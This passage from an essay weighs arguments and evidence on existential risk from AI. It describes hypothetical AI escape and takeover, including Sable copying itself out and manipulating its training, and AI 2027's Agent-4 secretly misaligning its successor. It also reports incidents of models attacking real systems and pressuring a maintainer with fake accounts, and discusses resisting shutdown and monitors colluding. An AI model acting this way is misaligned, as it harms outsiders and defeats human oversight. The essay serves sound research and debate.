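| It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 80% |
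| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 90% |
| It is much harder to build ones that won't seek power in unintended ways than ones that will but still look attractive to use | 40% | 58% |
| Some of them seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5% |
| The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
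| All six | About 5% | 1% |

Carlsmith's argument depends on the claim that a system would seek power without being told to, because power is useful for almost any goal. A system trying to raise a company's profits would do better with more money and computers, and it would fail if someone switched it off. If its goals were slightly wrong, it could therefore have a reason to resist correction. This differs from a hazard such as contamination from a damaged nuclear reactor, which is hard to clean up but doesn't act to prevent the cleanup.

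Carlsmith was less sure how hard the problem would be to prevent. Developers select systems that score well on measured behaviour, but they don't directly choose the systems' objectives. Testing should still reveal many problems, and companies have good reasons not to release a system that might act against them. He thought some might release one anyway because it was very profitable, a competitor was moving faster, or the system had hidden its aims. He also expected smaller failures to serve as warnings before any caused $1 trillion in damage, which is only about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina.

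Carlsmith called his 5 per cent estimate "highly-unstable". When he tried low and high probabilities for the premises, the total ranged from about 1 to 40 per cent. In May 2022 he raised it to more than 10 per cent, but he announced only the new total, so readers can't tell which premises he had come to think more likely. When he moved to Anthropic in November 2025, he wrote in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* that he was substantially more worried about misalignment than he took the median view there to be.

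The superforecasters thought dangerous systems were more likely than he did, but were much more confident that people would contain them. This changed his mind only somewhat. Their written arguments hadn't persuaded him much, and he was unsure how far to trust their record on questions about the distant future. He also regards the last premise as largely a matter of ethics.

Other critics think his method makes the risk look too small. The conjunction fallacy can make detailed stories seem too likely, but dividing an argument into many uncertain premises can make its conclusion seem too unlikely. The superforecasters' estimates for the separate premises multiply to about 0.2 per cent, a fifth of their direct estimate of the total risk. *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* objects to framing the question as how to avoid a catastrophe rather than how to reach a state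 where one is extremely unlikely. If reaching safety required four separate successes, each with an 80 per cent chance, the chance of reaching it would be 41 per cent. A commenter on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* objected that putting the risk at 5 per cent means being 95 per cent confident that there will be no such disaster.

Carlsmith replies that asking for a single overall estimate can hide steps that must all happen. He also restates the argument in terms of avoiding disaster and keeps his answers consistent, though he doubts that this removes the bias.

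### Yudkowsky and Soares's case

In their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make the much stronger claim that if anyone uses methods like today's to build an AI system far more capable than humans, everyone will die. They argue that training doesn't let developers choose what such a system will pursue, that almost anything it pursued would give it a use for the resources people need to live, and that people would not get a second try.

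The book illustrates this with a story about an AI system called Sable, summarised in *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (Barak, 2026). Sable develops a desire to escape, manipulates its own training to strengthen that desire, and copies itself out of its developer's control. It then creates a virus so that people desperate for a cure will give it computing power and access to physical resources. Showing that the virus wouldn't work would refute the story but not the book's argument, which doesn't depend on a virus.

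Yudkowsky and Soares's claim assumes that someone builds the system, whereas Carlsmith's 5 per cent allows for the possibility that nobody does. If his first two premises are true, his figures imply a risk of about 10 per cent. That is still far below near-certainty, although an APS system need not be as capable as the one they have in mind. Carlini disagrees with most of their book but objects to dismissing it as science fiction, since today's models would have sounded like science fiction five or ten years ago.

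### How the two approaches compare

The scenario in which criminals use AI to find software flaws makes a useful comparison.

| | Criminals exploiting software flaws | Carlsmith | Yudkowsky and Soares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who acts | A cybercrime group | AI systems with unintended goals, and the people who deploy them | An AI system far more capable than humans |
| Evidence | Exploit tests, records of attacks, patching times | Trends in capability, failures in training, expert judgement | How training works, and reasoning about goals |
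| What would count against it | Defenders patch flaws before criminals can use them | A cheap, reliable way to prevent power-seeking | A way to choose a system's goals that still works when it is far more capable |
| When | Now | By 2070 | Whenever someone builds the system |
| Scale | Up to billions of dollars | Permanent loss of human control | Extinction |
| Response it supports | Faster patching, restricted access, monitoring | Alignment research, caution about deployment | An international halt |

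The best argument for using scenarios is that people can find out who is right about them and act on the answer. A hospital can install a patch, but it can do very little about the claim that superhuman AI will kill everyone. People also tend to disagree less about scenarios. In the survey about computer worms, the median expert's estimate of the chance of a very damaging worm, if AI could help develop the exploits, was less than three times the median superforecaster's. By contrast, *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes 22 forecasters and experts who worked together on the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The concerned group's estimate was 20 per cent, more than 160 times the sceptical group's 0.12 per cent.

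The best reason to use broad arguments is that some mistakes can't be corrected. An analyst who underestimates criminals will soon learn this from break-ins, but someone who wrongly assumes that people can regain control of AI may discover the mistake only after control is lost for good. Broad arguments also draw attention to causes shared by many paths to catastrophe. If a capable AI system has a dangerous goal, it may respond to one blocked route by trying another, so it may be better to address the goal itself.

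### Can anyone test the premises?

Critics object that the premises of broad arguments are hard to test, though this is truer of some premises than others. Anyone can observe whether companies build systems that plan, and *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) breaks the argument into narrower questions, such as whether a system knows it is in training. No safe experiment could test whether a failure would grow to disempower all of humanity.

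Critics most often dispute the premise that AI systems will seek power. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that defenders of this premise support a modest claim, that AI systems would find power useful, but rely on a much stronger one, that they would want it enough to disempower humanity. Similarly, money would help most people achieve their goals, but most wouldn't rob a bank even if they could get away with it, because they care about other things too. Misalignment alone doesn't make a system dangerous either, since a misaligned system might only value green tea slightly too much.

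Some researchers have tried to prove mathematically that most goals give an agent reason to seek power. A 2021 theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues compares the ways of assigning the same set of values to an agent's possible outcomes. Suppose an agent can end up in five states, one of which is being switched off. If five different values are assigned to these states at random, being switched off has a one in five chance of getting the highest value. The agent would therefore prefer to stay on under most of the possible assignments.

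Thorstad replies that training doesn't shuffle values at random. There are many more ways to harm an old woman crossing the road than to help her, but this doesn't make a well-brought-up person likely to attack her. The theorem also uses "power" to mean being well placed to achieve one's goals, and those goals could include helping people.

This is a good objection to using the theorem as a forecast, but the objection leaves open whether real training produces dangerous goals. Thorstad also asks for a claim about "a wide range" of intelligent agents, while Carlsmith's argument requires only that some deployed systems seek power. If companies deploy thousands of different systems, even a rare failure could lead some of them to seek power, though they would not necessarily disempower everyone.

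Thorstad's evidence about language models is weaker. In a thought experiment by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, a superintelligent system is told to cure cancer quickly and gives everyone tumours so it can test treatments. Thorstad asked GPT-4o whether it would do this, and it refused on moral grounds. This is evidence that the model can recognise the problem, but it doesn't establish how a model would act during a long task.

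### Models that broke into real systems

In 2026, AI models broke into real computer systems that nobody had meant them to attack. Anthropic disclosed four such incidents between 30 July and 9 September. According to its report *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), testers had told Claude models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. One of them, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned because the models pursued their tasks recklessly and discounted evidence that their surroundings were real, but it found no attempt at concealment. Meta and Google also confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems during tests.

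In a separate and more troubling test by the UK AI Security Institute in July, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that no harm resulted. When researchers replayed the scenario and told the model that the target was a real, unrelated person, it attacked just as often. Yet when asked separately, it often answered that attacking would be harmful. Good answers to moral questions, like the one Thorstad got from GPT-4o, are therefore weak evidence of good behaviour.

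The mechanism was the same as in cyber misuse, but it was not misuse because no human intended to harm the real targets. Screening out suspicious customers wouldn't have helped, because the people using the models were legitimate testers. Better isolation of the test systems would have helped, and so would maintainers checking code from strangers. An analyst who begins by asking who wants to cause harm could easily miss cases like these.

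These incidents are mixed evidence for Carlsmith's argument. Capable systems did act against outsiders in ways their users hadn't intended. But the models seem to have been pursuing the tasks they were given rather than seeking power for their own purposes, and the damage was far less than $1 trillion.

Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, uses the term "bounded misalignment" for failures in which a model misunderstands its instructions or follows them too eagerly, but doesn't secretly pursue an unrelated goal. If models fail only in this way, developers can use one model to monitor another, because two models with different instructions won't collude towards a shared hidden aim. Evidence that they do collude would count strongly against Barak's view. Barak doesn't rule out that such scheming will emerge as models become more capable.

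### The chess argument

When critics ask how AI could defeat humanity, defenders of broad arguments often reply with chess. A club player who faces Stockfish, the best chess program, can't say which moves will beat them but can be almost certain of losing. The Elo rating system expresses this exactly. A player with rating *R* who faces an opponent with rating *S* has an expected score of

$$E = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(S - R)/400}}$$

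where a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½. Against an opponent rated 800 points higher, the expected score is about 0.01. The formula doesn't include a single move.

Someone who could predict all of a stronger player's moves would play just as well, so AI isn't necessarily safe just because nobody can describe how it would win.

But chess ratings summarise many games played under the same rules, and we have no comparable record of conflicts between people and superhuman AI. Chess players also start with equal forces. Stockfish would lose to a competent club player if it began with only its king and pawns, and people would control the power stations, chip factories and armies at the start of a conflict with AI. In some games, such as noughts and crosses, extra intelligence doesn't help, because even a careful child can always draw.

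The real world also differs from chess in a way that favours the AI system. Barak points out that a much more intelligent player may have strategies that the other side doesn't know exist, whereas both chess players know every legal move. But Barak thinks that if more computing power brings more intelligence, defenders who have most of the computing power and use it wisely could keep the advantage. Physical limits apply to unfamiliar strategies too. Steinhardt's calculation about hijacked home computers would apply to any plan that relied on them for that much computing.

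The chess argument also assumes an opponent that is much stronger and trying to win. Most of Carlsmith's premises are about whether anyone will build such an opponent, and chess provides no evidence on that.

### Can a list of scenarios be complete?

Defenders of broad arguments also object, as critics of the Reactor Safety Study did, that no list of scenarios is complete. An analyst might refute three routes to extinction, only for an AI system to use a fourth. This is true, but lists of defences are incomplete too, since people may find new ways to stop a threat. Incompleteness is therefore a reason to leave room for surprises, but analysts can't work out from it how much room to leave.

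Analysts can connect specific scenarios to broad arguments about extinction by asking what every route to it would require. *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, a 2025 RAND study, examined nuclear war, engineered pathogens and deliberate changes to the climate, and found that extinction would be very hard to bring about. Even a disease that killed 99.99 per cent of people would leave about 800,000 alive. The researchers couldn't describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, but they couldn't rule one out.

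They also identified abilities an AI system would need to cause human extinction. It would have to aim at extinction, control important physical systems, persuade or deceive people, and keep operating without human maintenance. Researchers can look for these abilities without knowing which route a system would take. The list fits extinction better than disempowerment, since an AI system could take permanent control without aiming at extinction. A system that didn't need to outlast humanity might not need to maintain itself either.

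Baum (2024), in *Assessing the Risk of Takeover Catastrophe from Large Language Models*, took a similar approach. Baum drew seven characteristics from earlier work on AI takeover and compared them with the language models of the time. Six concern ability and the seventh is dangerous goals:

$$R = P_T(C_1, \ldots, C_6) \times P_K(C_7)$$

Here *P<sub>T</sub>* is the probability that the system could take over, and *P<sub>K</sub>* is the probability of a takeover catastrophe if it could. Baum didn't put numbers into the formula, and warned that the characteristics might be neither necessary nor sufficient. The models fell well short of what takeover seemed to require, especially in planning. GPT-4, for example, struggled to write sentences that still made sense with the words in reverse order.

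That conclusion is now out of date for at least four of the abilities.

| Ability | Baum's assessment in 2024 | Evidence since then |
|---|---|---|
| Improving its own intelligence | Possible only in narrow areas | Companies use AI in the research that produces new models |
| Planning | Failed simple tests | An OpenAI model refuted an 80-year-old conjecture in geometry; a summary of its reasoning ran to 125 pages |
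| Manipulating people | Some ability to deceive | AI out-persuaded elite debaters in text conversations |
| Hacking | A tool for human attackers | Models broke into real systems without being told to attack them |

Baum proposed treating changes like these as warning signs that could justify stronger measures, including a halt to further development. Such changes don't establish that a takeover would succeed, but because Baum said in advance what to watch for, new evidence can change the assessment.

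### AI 2027 and Barak's five families

*AI 2027*, the story in which AI systems kill almost everyone in 2030, combines a broad argument with a detailed mechanism. In the story, a company uses each generation of AI to help build and align the next. Each generation is more capable than the last but may be less trustworthy. Eventually, Agent-4 secretly makes sure that its successor, Agent-5, is even more misaligned.

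Barak finds AI 2027 much more realistic than the Sable story, because it relies less on a sudden jump in ability and takes place in plausible companies and government agencies. He still thinks it has become less likely, and expects warning signs if events move toward it. The ending, in which the AI systems release biological weapons, is hard to assess. The step from Agent-4 to Agent-5 is easier to assess, because researchers can test whether a model that helps train another can pass on a hidden goal undetected.

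Barak divides the ways in which AI could lead to very bad outcomes into five overlapping families:

- catastrophic misuse, such as a cyberattack or biological attack
- misalignment and loss of control
- concentration of power among a few people
- a shift in world power towards authoritarian countries
- a "hot mess", in which many smaller problems combine

Barak guesses that if things go badly, the cause will probably be a hot mess. In one example, job losses turn the public against AI, a terrorist attack leads the American government to restrict new models, and China begins a secret programme of its own. Eventually one side believes it has a temporary advantage and strikes first. Barak compares this to the First World War, which no country intended to become a four-year global conflict. Someone who studied each danger separately could judge them all tolerable and miss how they combine. But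 almost any bad outcome would count as a hot mess, so the idea is hard to test.

The families are more useful for comparing remedies. Allowing only governments and trusted companies to use the best models would make misuse harder but concentrate power. Giving everyone access would do the reverse. Barak favours narrow restrictions aimed at measurable risks, along with steps that help in most of the scenarios, such as safety research, better cyber defences and checks on orders for synthetic DNA.

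### Carlini's two claims about "Doom"

Carlini uses "Doom" for outcomes in which AI kills everyone or permanently takes away human control. In *Machines of Ruthless Efficiency*, Carlini claims that Doom is "strictly less likely" than nearer harms such as automated fraud, surveillance and mass unemployment, and would come after them. Carlini reasons that an AI system capable of Doom would need to be highly intelligent and independent, and that less capable systems would already have done serious damage.

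Both claims are well supported for harms that have already happened, such as AI-written phishing, but less so for future harms. Carlini estimated at least a 10 per cent chance that American unemployment would exceed 10 per cent within five years if nobody intervened. Carlsmith's revised estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe is also above 10 per cent, but it covers the longer period to 2070.

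If *D* is Doom and *N* is a nearer harm, Doom is less likely only if

$$P(D \text{ and not } N) < P(N \text{ and not } D)$$

Carlini assumes that the left-hand side is close to zero because the nearer harms would come first in any world that ended in Doom. Carlini accepts that this assumption fails if a model goes from generally capable to superhuman within days or weeks, perhaps by rewriting its own code, because nobody would have time to learn from the nearer harms. Carlini thinks such a jump is unlikely. Even without a sudden jump, the assumption could fail if a company kept its most capable models to itself, since the public might then see few early harms.

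Carlini recommends working on nearer harms partly because policies that address them could later extend to Doom. This might not work even if the harms arrive in the expected order. Carlini describes a second exception in which surveillance and concentrated wealth arrive, but people get used to them while courts and lawmakers fall behind.

A less likely danger isn't necessarily less important. Suppose a nearer harm is certain to kill 10,000 people, while AI has a 0.12 per cent chance of killing all eight billion. Even at that probability, which is the sceptical group's estimate, the expected number of deaths from AI is 9.6 million.

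That calculation doesn't settle priorities either, because they should depend on how much a given effort would reduce each danger. If a project could prevent half of the 10,000 deaths, an equally expensive project on extinction would need to lower the risk by only about one in 1.6 million to save as many lives on average. Nobody can measure such a small change, and rare harms provide so little feedback that it is hard to tell whether the project achieved anything.

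In *Are large language models worth it?*, Carlini argues that priorities should depend on how capable models become. If models were certain to stop improving within about a year, Carlini would advise against working on speculative risks. If in two years they could do any task a person can, long-term risks would deserve much more attention. Carlini doesn't know which will happen and suggests writing down commitments in advance. For example, someone might support open release only as long as models can't easily help people make something as harmful as a nuclear weapon.

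### Do warnings about extinction distract from present harms?

Some critics object that the broad arguments draw attention away from people AI is already harming. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor warned in their book *AI Snake Oil* against letting existential risk "detract" from more immediate harms. According to Carlini, Kapoor has since said publicly that he regrets using that word.

The best direct evidence comes from Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi's *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). In three experiments, 10,800 people in the United States and Britain read headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, its immediate harms or its benefits. The headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, which already concerned them more.

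These experiments are good evidence that the public can worry about more than one kind of risk at once. They didn't measure how legislators spend their limited time or how foundations spend their limited money. Thorstad notes that the Future of Life Institute received more than $600 million for work on existential risk from AI. To know whether this left less money for work on present harms, we would need to know what the donor would otherwise have funded.

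Baum considers a related suspicion, that AI companies encourage fear of takeover to make their products seem more advanced. Baum finds this plausible but points out that companies have usually played down the risks of their products to protect their reputations and avoid regulation.

Carlini also doubts that the two kinds of safety research compete much for people, since an expert on labour markets can't easily switch to studying misalignment. By Carlini's rough count, about 80 per cent of the papers at a 2025 conference on language models were about making the models better, and at most 20 per cent were related to safety. Carlini would rather recruit researchers who work on improving models than move safety researchers from one kind of risk to another.

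Conflict is more likely over policy. Some people who fear extinction want every computer chip to report its calculations to a government authority, so that nobody can secretly train a dangerous model. Carlini thinks this would be reasonable for someone who expects everyone to die otherwise, but extremely heavy-handed for someone who doesn't. For people who mainly worry about government surveillance, the reporting would add to the harm they want to prevent.
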